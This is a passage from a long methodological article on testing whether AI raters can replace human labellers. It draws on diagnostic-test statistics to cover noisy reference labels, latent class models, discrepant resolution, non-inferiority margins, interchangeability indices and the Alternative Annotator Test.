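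Label errors that are independent of a test's own errors make a good test look worse than it is. In *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, a simulated test's apparent accuracy falls steadily as the labels get worse. Errors that the labels share with the test make it look better than it is. According to *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing medical AI models, a model can seem accurate because it reproduces past clinical bias.

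The distortion can be severe when the condition is rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 replies are truly unacceptable and that a person judges 90% of each kind correctly. The person flags 90 of the 100 bad replies and also 90 of the 900 good ones. Here are two imaginary AI raters judging the same replies:

| The truth and the person's label | Replies | Perfect rater flags | Flawed rater flags |
|---|---|---|---|
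| Unacceptable, person flagged it | 90 | 90 | 72 |
| Unacceptable, person missed it | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Acceptable, person flagged it | 90 | 0 | 18 |
| Acceptable, person accepted it | 810 | 0 | 16 |

Each AI rater flags 90 of the 180 replies that the person flagged, so a developer who treated the person's labels as the truth would calculate a sensitivity of 50% for both. The apparent specificity would be 98.8% for the perfect rater and 97.3% for the flawed one. In fact, the perfect rater catches every bad reply and the flawed one catches 78%.

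### Correcting for known human errors

A developer who knows how often people err can try to correct for it, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the calculation. Let *x* be the number of truly unacceptable replies that the AI rater flags and *y* the number of acceptable ones. The person in the example flags 90% of bad replies and 10% of good ones, so

0.9*x* + 0.1*y* = replies that both flag,

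0.1*x* + 0.9*y* = replies that only the AI rater flags.

For the perfect rater, the right-hand sides are 90 and 10, and the solution is *x* = 100 and *y* = 0, which is correct. For the flawed rater, they are 90 and 22, which gives *x* = 98.5 and *y* = 13.5. The flawed rater's corrected sensitivity is therefore 98.5%, but its true sensitivity is 78%.

The equations assume that the AI rater's errors are independent of the person's, but the flawed rater wrongly flags 20% of the good replies that the person wrongly flagged and only 2% of the other good replies. The calculation counts these shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy.

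The developer also needs to know the person's error rates. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, found seven such correction methods in medicine, all of which require knowing how accurate the imperfect standard is. For AI raters, one way to estimate people's error rates is to mix items with known answers into their ordinary work, provided that those items are as hard as the rest.

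### Expert panels and composite standards

Another response is to build a better standard by taking the majority label from several people. If three people are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right on 97.2% of items. But a majority vote doesn't correct an error they all make because none of them knows the relevant theorem.

Medicine often uses expert panels for diagnosis where no single test is good enough, as in dementia and heart failure. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) reviewed 81 studies that used such panels in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*. Of the 63 that gave the panel's size, 47 used only two or three experts. Of all 81, 83% left out details needed to repeat the process, and only 17 studies gave figures for how consistently the experts judged. *Missing values and inconclusive results in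 diagnostic studies* lists the influence of "strong personalities" as one risk of panel discussion.

A panel that sees the result of the new test may give it too much weight, which makes the test look more accurate than it is. Researchers call this incorporation bias. Hiding the result can also cause mistakes, because the panel has less information. Bertens and colleagues describe a compromise in which the panel gives one verdict before seeing the result and another after. Experts checking an AI rater could likewise judge a reply on their own, then read the rater's reasons and judge it again. The developer could then see how many verdicts changed, but not whether the changes were corrections or mistakes.

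*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) shows why developers might want an AI rater's help. The researchers were labelling factual errors in medical text and worried that their annotators had missed some, so they had GPT-5 search the same text. They then chose 834 sections for another round of judgment, including 402 where the annotators disagreed with each other and 389 where an annotator disagreed with GPT-5. This review could catch errors the annotators had missed. But the resulting labels would be a poor standard for testing GPT-5, because GPT-5 helped decide which human labels were reviewed.

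A composite reference standard replaces discussion with a fixed rule. For example, a program might count as faulty if it fails an automated test or if a reviewer finds a bug. If each check is right 90% of the time on both faulty and sound programs, and they err independently, this rule catches 99% of faulty programs but clears only 81% of sound ones. If a program counts as faulty only when both checks flag it, the rule catches 81% of faulty programs and clears 99% of sound ones. A fixed rule is transparent and treats every item alike, but whoever chooses it decides which kind of error will be more common. The rule must also leave out the AI rater's verdict.

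### Latent class models

Latent class models are designed to estimate each rater's accuracy without a trusted standard. They treat the true label as unobserved (latent) and rely on the pattern of agreement among several raters. The approach goes back at least to Dawid and Skene in 1979.

A simple version assumes that each rater is equally accurate on good and bad items. Let a rater's skill *c* be twice its accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. If raters 1 and 2 err independently and agree on a share *A*₁₂ of items, then 2*A*₁₂ − 1 = *c*₁*c*₂. Three raters give three such equations, which combine into

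*c*₁² = (2*A*₁₂ − 1)(2*A*₁₃ − 1) / (2*A*₂₃ − 1).

In the opening example, the perfect AI rater agrees with each of the two people on 90% of replies, and the people agree with each other on 82%. Without using any known answers, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.64 = 1, which is the correct value for a perfect rater.

Now suppose a second AI rater replaces one of the people. Both AI raters are right on 80% of replies and make exactly the same mistakes, while the remaining person is still right on 90%. The AI raters agree with each other on every reply and with the person on 74%. The same formula now gives the AI raters an accuracy of 100% and the person an accuracy of 74%. Nobody could detect this error from the data, because the equations fit these figures exactly.

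Shared errors of this kind are common among language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between two AI raters' errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes that *k* such raters are worth is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.391),

which is about 2.2 for nine raters. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, about 5% of the total, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Some of the 51 might be mistakes in the benchmark's labels, since nine correct raters would also disagree with a wrong label together.

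More elaborate statistical models allow for shared errors, but the analyst has to specify how the errors are shared. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues note that models with different assumptions can all fit the data well and still give different accuracy estimates. The FDA therefore recommends reporting a range of results from several models. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the assumption that errors are independent, because language models share training data and methods. Its approach gives a range of possible answers, which only outside validation can narrow.

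Other models need a single AI rater and many repeated ratings. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes one that can work without human labels under some conditions, but it then relies more heavily on its assumptions. Repeated ratings alone can't reveal a systematic error, such as an AI rater rejecting every reply that mentions a drug dose.

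Some statistical models start from the assumption that human raters are probably accurate. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) uses a model that, before any data are included, makes every level of accuracy equally likely for an AI rater but high accuracy more likely for a human one. That may well be reasonable, but a developer can't then cite the model's output as independent evidence that the people were right.

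### The fair umpire

Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, proposed a way around the missing truth. Instead of estimating how accurate each test is, researchers look at what happens to the patients on whom the tests disagree. They set out three principles:

1. The consequences of choosing one test over the other are easiest to see in the cases where the two disagree.
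2. Settling these cases requires a fair umpire, meaning a further test that can tell sick patients from healthy ones and does not favour either test. It need not be perfect.
3. The umpire can be a consequence, such as how the disease progresses or whether treatment works. It can also be exposure to a known cause or the result of another test.

Bell, Semsarian and Doust (2020), in *Why We Might Not Need to Stress About Ruling Out Inducible Myocardial Ischemia*, applied the idea to a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Other researchers had compared the test with heart scans in 1,896 patients and found that it could not safely rule out the poor blood flow that the scans detect. Bell and colleagues instead judged both tests by later deaths. Death rates differed more between patients with high and low troponin than between those with abnormal and normal scans,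 so the blood test may better identify who is in danger. The comparison is rough because patients were divided into four groups by troponin but only two by scan, and the highest and lowest of four groups tend to differ more than two halves do.

In the same data, patients with abnormal scans were more likely to have a procedure to restore blood flow. This was not a fair test of the scans, because the doctors who chose the procedure had seen the scan results.

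For an AI rater that reviews computer code, the umpire could be a bug that someone discovers later. Suppose that a person and an AI rater review 1,000 code changes and disagree on 100. The company runs all 100 in an internal test version, without fixing anything that either reviewer objected to, and waits six months:

| | Changes | Serious bug appeared | No bug appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI rater objected | 60 | 24 | 36 |
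| Only the person objected | 40 | 4 | 36 |

Using the AI rater in place of the person would have caught 20 more of these bugs, with the same number of apparently needless objections. Six months of use won't expose every bug, but that does not matter much if it exposes the same share in both groups. The comparison would underrate the AI rater if it mostly found security holes that nobody happened to exploit, and would underrate the person if engineers had fixed the problems the person raised, because those bugs could never appear.

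A verified answer can do the same job. If two raters disagree about whether a mathematical proof is valid, a formal proof checker can show which is right, provided someone has translated the proof faithfully into formal language.

Another language model is a riskier choice, since it may share the AI rater's errors. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a group of AI raters disagreed with a human grader on 121 of 1,000 proofs. GPT-5.5 then regraded 40 of these without seeing the earlier grades. Of the 25 that the AI raters had passed and the human had failed, GPT-5.5 agreed with the human on 15 and with the AI raters on 10. So it did not simply agree with the other AI raters, but its grades did not settle much either. Some disputes were about what the competition's rules allow, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without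 proving it. Even when GPT-5.5 agreed with the human that a proof should fail, their scores differed by 2.9 points on average.

Many judgments, such as whether a reply is slightly condescending, have no consequence that anyone can observe. In *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests* (2026), White, Langendam and colleagues screened 5,396 studies and found only 13 on how to establish a new standard. They concluded that medicine still needs formal guidance on doing so.

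### Re-checking only the disagreements

A fair umpire can show which of two raters is right more often on disputed items, but it can't show how accurate either one is. Researchers often try to estimate accuracy anyway by re-checking the items on which the new test and the old one disagree, correcting the old result wherever the re-check contradicts it, and recalculating. This is called discrepant resolution, and the FDA rejects accuracy figures based on it.

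In the agency's example, the new test and an imperfect older one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. A reference standard then resolves the nine disagreements, eight of them in favour of the new test. After these corrections, the new test appears to agree with the truth on 219 patients, or 99.5%, and to have a sensitivity of 97.8%.

Its real sensitivity is 86.3%. The two tests agreed on 211 patients, whom nobody re-checked, and both were wrong about seven of them. The new test therefore made eight mistakes and the old one 15, but the corrected table shows only one and eight. Re-checking only the disagreements gives the correct difference of seven mistakes, but it can't show whether the new test made about half as many mistakes as the old one or an eighth as many.

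The procedure can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse, so apparent agreement can only rise. Even a coin toss would match the new test on four or five of the nine disputed patients, on average, and raise apparent agreement to about 98%.

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people re-judged cases in which GPT or Gemini disagreed with a benchmark's human label about whether a text contained made-up claims. Both models' accuracy rose under the new labels. Some of the old labels were probably wrong, but the models' average accuracy could not have fallen, because nobody re-judged the cases in which both models agreed with the label.

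*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) handles wrong labels more carefully. It compares an AI rater called JEV with GPT-6 Astra on 990 items. People who could not see the benchmark's labels re-judged every item that at least one of the two got wrong, along with a control sample of items that both got right. The paper presents the corrected figures as "a sensitivity analysis, not a new accuracy".

The FDA says that to get valid accuracy figures, researchers must apply a true reference standard to at least some of the agreed cases as well as the disputed ones. Suppose an AI rater and a person agree on 900 items and disagree on 100. A developer could have experts check all 100 disagreements and a random 100 of the agreed items. If both raters were wrong on three of the 100 agreed items, the developer would estimate 27 shared mistakes among all 900 and count them against both raters.

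### A case where agreement may be good evidence

In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) studied AI systems that answer questions about medical images. They had GPT-5 mini decide whether each answer was correct, given the question, the image and the answer key. For multiple-choice and other questions with short, fixed answers, they compared its verdicts with those of a string matcher, a program that checks whether an answer's text matches the key.

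GPT-5 mini and the matcher agreed on 97.9% of 128,613 answers. One of the researchers examined 150 of the 2,682 disagreements and found that GPT-5 mini was right in 91.3% of them. If GPT-5 mini was wrong in the same share of all the disagreements, 8.7%, it made about 230 mistakes, so the researchers put its error rate at 0.18%.

That figure assumes that GPT-5 mini was right every time it agreed with the matcher. If both were wrong on 0.1% of the answers they agreed on, the error rate would be 0.28%, and at 1% it would be 1.2%. The SLAKE dataset was also overrepresented, supplying 49 of the 150 cases but only about 14% of all disagreements, and GPT-5 mini was right on all 49. Weighting the datasets by their share of disagreements raises the original estimate to about 0.23%.

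The assumption is still more defensible here than in most studies, because the two methods fail for different reasons. The matcher makes errors on synonyms, formatting and different ways of writing option letters. GPT-5 mini can handle all of these but might misjudge an answer's meaning. Two people, or two language models, would be much more likely to make the same mistake. About 84% of the answers also came from a multiple-choice test, where an option that matches the key is correct almost by definition.

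However, both methods rely on the same answer key, and no clinician checked the labels. If the key gives the wrong diagnosis, both methods will mark a wrong answer as correct. The 0.18% therefore estimates how often GPT-5 mini misapplies the key, not how often it accepts medically wrong answers.

The matcher can't handle free-text answers, so Khanmohammadi and colleagues had the same researcher label 200 of them without seeing GPT-5 mini's verdicts, half of which were positive and half negative. This design covers agreements as well as disagreements. The researcher and GPT-5 mini agreed on 96.5% of the answers, and GPT-5 mini was stricter in six of the seven disagreements. The researcher was not a medical expert and could not say which of the two was right in those seven cases.

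### Items with several reasonable answers

Human labels can also mislead when nobody has made a mistake. A person asked whether a sarcastic comment is toxic may think "yes" and "no" are both reasonable, depending on the context or on what "toxic" means. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It differs from disagreement between raters because a single rater can see more than one acceptable answer.

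Most studies use forced choice, in which each rater must pick one answer. The alternative is to have each rater mark every answer they consider reasonable, which is called a response set. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal the response sets unless the instructions specify how to choose when several answers fit.

Suppose 30% of raters pick "toxic" for a comment and 70% pick "not toxic". If none of the 70% would also accept "toxic", then 30% of raters consider that label reasonable. If 30% of those who picked "not toxic" would also accept "toxic", the share rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51%. A moderator who removes any comment that at least half of raters consider reasonable to call toxic would keep this one in the first case and remove it in the second, although the raters' forced choices are the same in both.

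An AI rater may accept both "toxic" and "not toxic" as reasonable labels for a comment, as people do. If it has to pick one, it may still pick "toxic" where most people pick "not toxic", which would make it look inaccurate. Another AI rater could match people's picks while treating only one label as reasonable, even though the comment is open to interpretation.

Guerdan and colleagues compared eight language models on 11 rating tasks. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices and Mistral Small came seventh. The researchers also used response sets to measure whether each model would remove the same comments as people. On that measure, Mistral Small came first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 30% worse. On some other tasks, the same model came first under both methods.

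The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people would have accepted a second answer. They tried a range of values based on how the models behaved. The experiments therefore show that using forced choices can lead to selecting the wrong AI rater, but not how often this happens with real people.

The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "maybe" and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Where forced-choice labels already exist, a developer can collect both forced-choice labels and response sets for a small sample, then use them to estimate response sets for the rest. In the experiments, a sample of 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item. Guerdan and colleagues let whoever uses the ratings decide how to treat ambiguous items, since a moderator and a researcher may want different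 things.

### When human judgment is the target

All these methods assume that a correct answer exists independently of the human label. For some questions that is doubtful. If a developer wants to know which of two replies a user prefers, the user's preference is the correct answer, and an AI rater that contradicts it has made a wrong prediction.

Authority can work in a similar way. Suppose a company gives a council the power to decide what the company's chatbot may say about elections. Until the council rules on a borderline reply, there may be no fact about whether the reply is allowed. People may also accept the ruling because the council's members are accountable for their decisions. In that case, an AI rater that predicted every ruling correctly would only be forecasting the council's decisions, and its accuracy alone would not justify replacing the council.

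This argument holds for some labels, but others can still be wrong. A user can click the wrong button, and a council member can misread a reply. In the study of AI safety proposals, more careful reading could have settled many of the disagreements caused by misreading, but not those caused by valuing novelty differently.

A useful test is whether the person would withdraw the label after learning what they had overlooked. A user who preferred a reply because it sounded confident would probably change their mind on discovering that it gave a dangerous drug dose, but a user who chose a reply because they like short ones would keep the label. Many preference labels mix factual judgments with taste, so a developer may need to check the facts separately and leave only taste to the user.

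A single item can need some labels that are matters of fact and others that may be matters of judgment. When two people graded the same solution for *IMProofBench*, they agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct and 68.9% of the time on whether the solution showed mathematical insight. The final result is right or wrong whatever the graders think, but it is much less clear whether "insight" has a correct answer beyond the judgment of good mathematicians.

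Even when the goal is to match human judgment, the developer has to decide whose judgment to use. If 60% of users prefer one reply and 40% prefer the other, an AI rater that always picks the majority's choice will disagree with 40% of users. A single human labeller will disagree with at least as many, and with 60% if that person is in the minority. A fairer requirement is that the AI rater disagree with people no more than they disagree with each other, which is the idea behind interchangeability.

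## Showing that an AI rater is interchangeable with a human

Finding "no significant difference" between the results of a cheaper test and the existing one doesn't show that the two are equal, although it is a common defence of the cheaper test. A small enough study will show no significant difference between almost any two tests. Suppose an AI rater is right 10 percentage points less often than staff, and exactly one of the two is right on a fifth of replies. A study of 60 replies would still, more often than not, show no significant difference.

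Omoumi and Obuchowski (2021), in *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard*, discuss four studies that all concluded radiologists could leave out one type of image when scanning worn spines. One research group concluded this because the number of abnormalities detected did not differ significantly with and without that type of image. Omoumi and Obuchowski object that such comparisons have little power to detect small but important differences, and that they compare totals instead of individual patients. Similarly, an AI rater and a person could each flag 50 replies out of 1,000 with none in common.

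### Non-inferiority and equivalence

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developer assumes that the AI rater is unacceptably worse than people and needs data to reject that assumption. "Unacceptably worse" means worse by more than the non-inferiority margin, which is fixed in advance as the largest loss of quality that would be acceptable in a cheaper substitute.

Say the developer sets a margin of three percentage points and compares staff and the AI rater with an expert panel's verdicts on 600 replies. Staff are right on 510 (85%) and the AI rater on 504 (84%), a difference of −1 point. If exactly one of them is right on 20% of the replies, the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4 to +2. The interval includes zero, so the study has not shown that the AI rater is worse. It also includes −4, a bigger loss than the developer would accept, so the study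 has not shown non-inferiority either, and the developer needs more data.

To pass, the whole interval has to lie above −3. With a 90% interval, a rater that is really three points worse has a 5% chance of passing by luck, which statisticians call a one-sided 5% test. An equivalence test also sets a limit on the other side, so the interval has to lie between −3 and +3. Here is how the same margin applies to several possible results:

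| 90% interval (AI rater minus staff) | Does it show a difference? | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to +2 | No | Not shown | Not shown |
| −2 to +2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| −2.5 to −0.5 | Yes, worse | Yes | Yes |
| +1 to +6 | Yes, better | Yes | Not shown |

An AI rater can be measurably worse than staff and still pass if the loss is no larger than the developer decided beforehand to accept. Non-inferiority is usually the right test when a study measures accuracy, because higher accuracy is no reason to reject a rater. An equivalence test makes more sense for measures where higher is not clearly better, such as how closely the members of a panel agree.

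### How many items a test needs

If the two raters are equally accurate, the number of items needed for an 80% chance of passing a one-sided 5% test is about

*n* = 6.18 × *d* / *m*²,

where *d* is the share of items on which exactly one of the raters is right and *m* is the margin. The 6.18 comes from the chosen error rates: (1.645 + 0.842)². With *d* at 20% and a margin of three points, *n* is 6.18 × 0.20 / 0.03², or about 1,400 items that both raters judge and that have a trusted answer.

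Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed. A five-point margin requires about 500 items, and a one-point margin about 12,400. If the AI rater is really one point worse, only two points of the three-point margin remain, and the developer needs about 3,100 items. Testing for equivalence instead of non-inferiority raises the original 1,400 to about 1,900.

These figures are for overall accuracy. To show that the AI rater catches nearly as many unacceptable replies as staff, the developer needs 1,400 unacceptable replies. If 5% of replies are unacceptable, experts would have to judge a random sample of about 28,000 replies to find that many.

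### Interchangeability

Showing non-inferiority in accuracy requires a reference standard, which often doesn't exist. Testing interchangeability doesn't require one, because it measures how individual results change when an AI rater replaces one person. If the AI rater disagrees with people no more than they disagree with each other, the replacement adds no disagreement.

Nancy Obuchowski and colleagues set out the method for medical scans in *Testing for Interchangeability of Imaging Tests* (2014). For verdicts such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", their individual equivalence index is

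(share of items on which two people agree) − (share on which the AI rater and a person agree).

For scores, the index is the average squared difference between the AI rater and a person, minus the average squared difference between two people. A higher index always means that replacing a person with the AI rater adds more disagreement. The AI rater passes if the upper end of the index's confidence interval is below a limit fixed in advance.

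One of their examples is a semi-automated way of choosing the size of an artificial heart valve from a scan. It gave the same size as an expert's manual measurement 87.6% of the time, while two manual measurements by the expert led to the same size in 103 of 109 patients (94.5%). The index is the difference, 6.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.7 to 12.2. Switching to the semi-automated method would therefore change the valve size for more patients than repeating the manual measurement would.

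For an AI rater, suppose that two staff members and the AI rater each judge 200 replies, and that the developer will accept up to five points of added disagreement. The table shows this case next to one with less consistent staff:

| | Consistent staff | Noisy staff |
|---|---|---|
| Staff agree, and the AI rater agrees with them | 147 | 117 |
| Staff agree, and the AI rater contradicts both | 23 | 23 |
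| Staff disagree, so the AI rater agrees with one of them | 30 | 60 |
| Agreement between the two staff members | 85% | 70% |
| Average agreement between the AI rater and a staff member | 81% | 73.5% |
| Individual equivalence index | 4 points | −3.5 points |
| 90% confidence interval | −0.5 to 8.5 | −8.6 to 1.6 |

With consistent staff, the AI rater doesn't pass, because although the estimate of four points is within the limit, the interval extends past the limit to 8.5. With noisy staff it passes easily, although it contradicts a slightly larger share of their joint verdicts (23 of 140, compared with 23 of 170). If staff tossed coins, an AI rater that also tossed a coin would be perfectly interchangeable with them. A developer should therefore publish the agreement between people next to the index.

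*MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy*, the study of spine scans that Omoumi and Obuchowski recommend as a model, calculated a confidence interval by recomputing the index on 1,000 random resamples of its patients. *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index*, a study of children's hip X-rays, shows how to collect the human side of the data. Four doctors measured every image twice, at least four weeks apart so they would not remember their earlier answers. The researchers set a limit of three degrees beforehand.

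### Bias that consistency can hide

The index for scores has a weakness that matters more for AI raters than for scans. In its simplest form it equals

(average AI score − average human score)² + (AI rater's random variation) − (human's random variation),

with each random variation expressed as a variance, the square of the standard deviation. A very consistent rater can therefore offset a systematic error. If a person's scores for the same answer vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and an AI rater has no random error but scores everything 0.8 points too high, the index is 0.64 + 0 − 0.64 = 0. The AI rater would count as interchangeable even though its scores would push many borderline answers over a pass mark. The developer should report the average difference separately.

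Barnhart, Kosinski and Haber divide the index by the human's random variation in *Assessing Individual Agreement* (2007). They adapted the idea from drug regulation, where the FDA wanted to know whether a patient could safely switch from one version of a drug to another. The FDA's limit allows the average squared difference between the new method and the reference to be up to about 2.25 times that between two readings from the reference.

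An AI rater can differ more from a person when people's own scores are noisier. If people's repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the typical difference (root mean square) between the AI rater and a person can be up to 0.85 points. If the standard deviation is 0.8, the difference can be up to 1.7 points.

Several of their examples fail this standard even though their agreement figures look excellent. Two instruments for measuring knee angle had an intraclass correlation of 0.961, largely because the angles varied so much among the 29 people measured. But the squared differences between the instruments were about four times as large as those between repeat readings on the older one. A semi-automatic blood pressure monitor also failed against two trained observers, who agreed very well with each other.

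Medical researchers now apply these methods to AI. *Automated bone age assessment in a German pediatric cohort* used the equivalence index to compare software with three doctors who estimated children's skeletal age from X-rays. *Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real‐world patients* used the scaled version of the index for heart ultrasound.

Interchangeability doesn't measure accuracy, so an AI rater that makes the same mistakes as people can pass, and a more accurate one can fail. Omoumi and Obuchowski add that a new method must be interchangeable for everything the old one provides. For example, the images that radiologists wanted to leave out also help them spot diseased bone marrow. Similarly, staff who check replies against a policy may notice a new kind of abuse that isn't in the policy.

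### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a related test specifically for language models. It requires at least three people who have labelled the same items, and it checks whether the AI rater matches the group better than an individual member does. The steps are:

1. **Leave one person out.** For each item, calculate how well the AI rater's label matches those of the remaining people, for example as the share of them who gave the same label. Do the same for the person left out.
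2. **Compute two advantage probabilities.** The AI rater's is the share of items on which it matches the others at least as well as the person does. The person's is the share on which they match the others at least as well as the AI rater does. Ties count for both.
3. **Subtract an allowance, ε (epsilon), from the person's probability**, because the AI rater is cheaper. A statistical test then checks whether the AI rater's probability is significantly higher than the reduced figure.
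4. **Repeat for each person, then correct for multiple tests.** Running several tests gives the AI rater several chances to win by luck. The correction keeps the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5%.
5. **Calculate the winning rate**, the share of people the AI rater beats. It passes with a rate of at least one half.

Suppose three people label 100 replies. With the first person left out, the AI rater matches the other two better on 12 replies, the first person does on 16, and they tie on 72. Counting ties for both, the AI rater's advantage probability is 84% and the person's is 88%. With an ε of 0.2, the AI rater needs to beat 68%, and it does so significantly (*p* = 0.002). With an ε of 0.1, it needs to beat 78%, and its 84% is not significantly higher (*p* = 0.13). To pass overall, it has to beat two of the three people, typically with *p*-values below about 0.018 because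 of the correction.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets, from restaurant reviews to images of skin lesions, with six models of the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 generation. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. The exception was MT-Bench, where the task is comparing chatbot answers, which is close to how AI raters produce preference labels.

A pass on a whole dataset could also hide failures on parts of it. On the skin images, all the models tested passed on colour features, such as a bluish glow, but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. When they rated emotional support for queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the other nine questions.

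Other researchers have adopted the test, sometimes with data it does not suit. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 people rate only ten pairs each, far too few to test each person separately, so it reported the AI rater's average advantage probability instead. That figure can make the AI rater look better than it is, because ties count in its favour. In the example above, the figure was 84% even though the AI rater did slightly worse than the person. For *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), three graduate students could discard any item they felt unable to judge, so the test left out items that people found hardest.

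### Epsilon as a margin

Epsilon (ε) is a non-inferiority margin, and the test's result depends heavily on its value. Calderon and colleagues found in their experiments that nearly every model failed on nearly every dataset when ε was below 0.05, and nearly every model passed when it was above 0.3. They recommend 0.2 when the human raters are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers.

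Calderon and colleagues suggest a larger margin for experts because experts cost more, so replacing them saves more, and because experts are more reliable, which makes them harder to beat. But developers tend to hire experts where mistakes would be serious, which is a reason for a smaller margin. Calderon and colleagues also list how serious mistakes would be among the considerations, and they accept any margin that researchers can justify, but their rule of thumb doesn't take the seriousness of mistakes into account.

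An ε of 0.2 is very generous when most items are easy. If the AI rater and the person tie on 90% of items, the person's advantage can't exceed ten points, so the AI rater stays within the 20-point allowance however it rates the rest. Calderon and colleagues found such a case among ratings of whether summaries were factually consistent. Because 89% of the summaries got the top score of 5, an AI rater that gave every summary a 5 would pass.

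The same problem would affect a developer who looks for rare bad replies. Suppose three people all flag the same five replies out of 100, and an AI rater approves everything. Each person ties with the AI rater on 95 replies and does better on five, an advantage of 0.05. Even with the strictest recommended ε, 0.1, the AI rater counts as beating all three people and gets a perfect winning rate, although it caught none of the bad replies.

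Calderon and colleagues offer a correction that gives each type of label equal weight. The five bad replies together would then count as much as the 95 good ones, and the AI rater would fail. But putting half the weight on five replies makes the result uncertain. By the formula they use, the 100 replies would carry only as much information as 19 equally weighted ones.

### What 50 to 100 items can detect

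Calderon and colleagues say that 50 to 100 items are usually enough. That is far below the 1,400 calculated earlier, mainly because the margin is much wider. With *d* at 20% and a margin of 20 points, about 31 items give an 80% chance of passing a single test. A sample this small can show only that an AI rater is not drastically worse than a person.

A small random sample reveals very little about rare failures. If an AI rater mishandles a kind of reply that makes up 1% of traffic, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no such reply, and a sample of 50 has a 61% chance. Even if the AI rater made no mistakes on 100 items, its true error rate could still be about 3%, or 30,000 mistakes in a million replies.

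*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), co-written by three of the original test's designers, proposes a successor that doesn't require the same people to label every item. The new test repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the AI rater's label, and compares agreement in the mixed panels with agreement in the all-human ones. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, discounts agreement by chance but works for any number of raters. The AI rater passes if, allowing for uncertainty, it raises disagreement by no more than 10%.

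This margin shrinks as people agree more. If their alpha is 0.9, disagreement is 0.1 and the AI rater can add only 0.01 to it. If their alpha is 0.05, the AI rater can add 0.095, which is more than the 0.05 of agreement they had. Omar and colleagues found that a rater giving random labels could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and they advise against running the test when human agreement is below 0.2.

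They also checked whether more accurate raters are more likely to pass. In simulations with known answers and 100 items, 88% of the AI raters that were more accurate than the simulated people passed, compared with fewer than 5% of the less accurate ones. On real photographs with known contents, people were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is encouraging, though naming the object in a photo leaves less room for shared mistakes than judging a chatbot's advice.

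Even recent models often fail the test. With one standard prompt, 71 of 201 pairings of a model and a dataset passed. Omar and colleagues found that 95 passed with at least one of up to five prompting methods, but trying several methods also gave each model more chances to pass by luck. No model passed on the dataset about loneliness. Alpha among the human raters there was 0.90, and replacing one label in three with a model's lowered it to between 0.18 and 0.61.

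### Blending into a crowd

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) used an equivalence test. They replaced each member of a group in turn with GPT-4o mini and checked whether the group's alpha stayed about the same. They set the allowed change at a fraction of the difference in alpha between two groups of people who had rated the same items.

The model passed on film ratings (*p* = 0.004) but not on judging whether political statements were true (*p* = 0.155). He and colleagues suggest that film ratings mostly reflect widely shared opinions, whereas fact-checking takes knowledge and evidence. Their averages don't clearly support this. On the political statements, average alpha was 0.098 for the all-human group and 0.100 with the model in it, so the model hardly changed agreement. It failed because the result was too uncertain. This doesn't show that the model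 judged differently from people, just as "no significant difference" doesn't show that two groups are equal.

The test is also poor at detecting bad raters in a large group. The political group had 43 members, so replacing one of them barely changes alpha. When He and colleagues substituted random labels, alpha fell only from 0.098 to 0.090, well within the margin of 0.034. The random labels did not pass, but with a *p*-value of 0.092 they came closer to passing than GPT-4o mini did. The margin was also very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.030 across repeated runs.

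Another problem is that He and colleagues calculated the *p*-values from the number of random resamples of the data, which a computer can increase at will, instead of the number of items people rated. On the film ratings, *p* tended to fall as they added resamples, although resampling adds no new evidence.

### Scoring like a typical human

Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, compared 54 models with three trained annotators on 1,994 answers to factual questions. Each rater scored how well an answer matched a reference answer. Han and colleagues dropped the 18 models whose scores correlated below 0.80 with the human average. For each of the remaining 36, they calculated kappa with each annotator and averaged the results. They then converted this average to a *z*-score by subtracting the average kappa between humans and dividing by the standard deviation of the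 human kappas.

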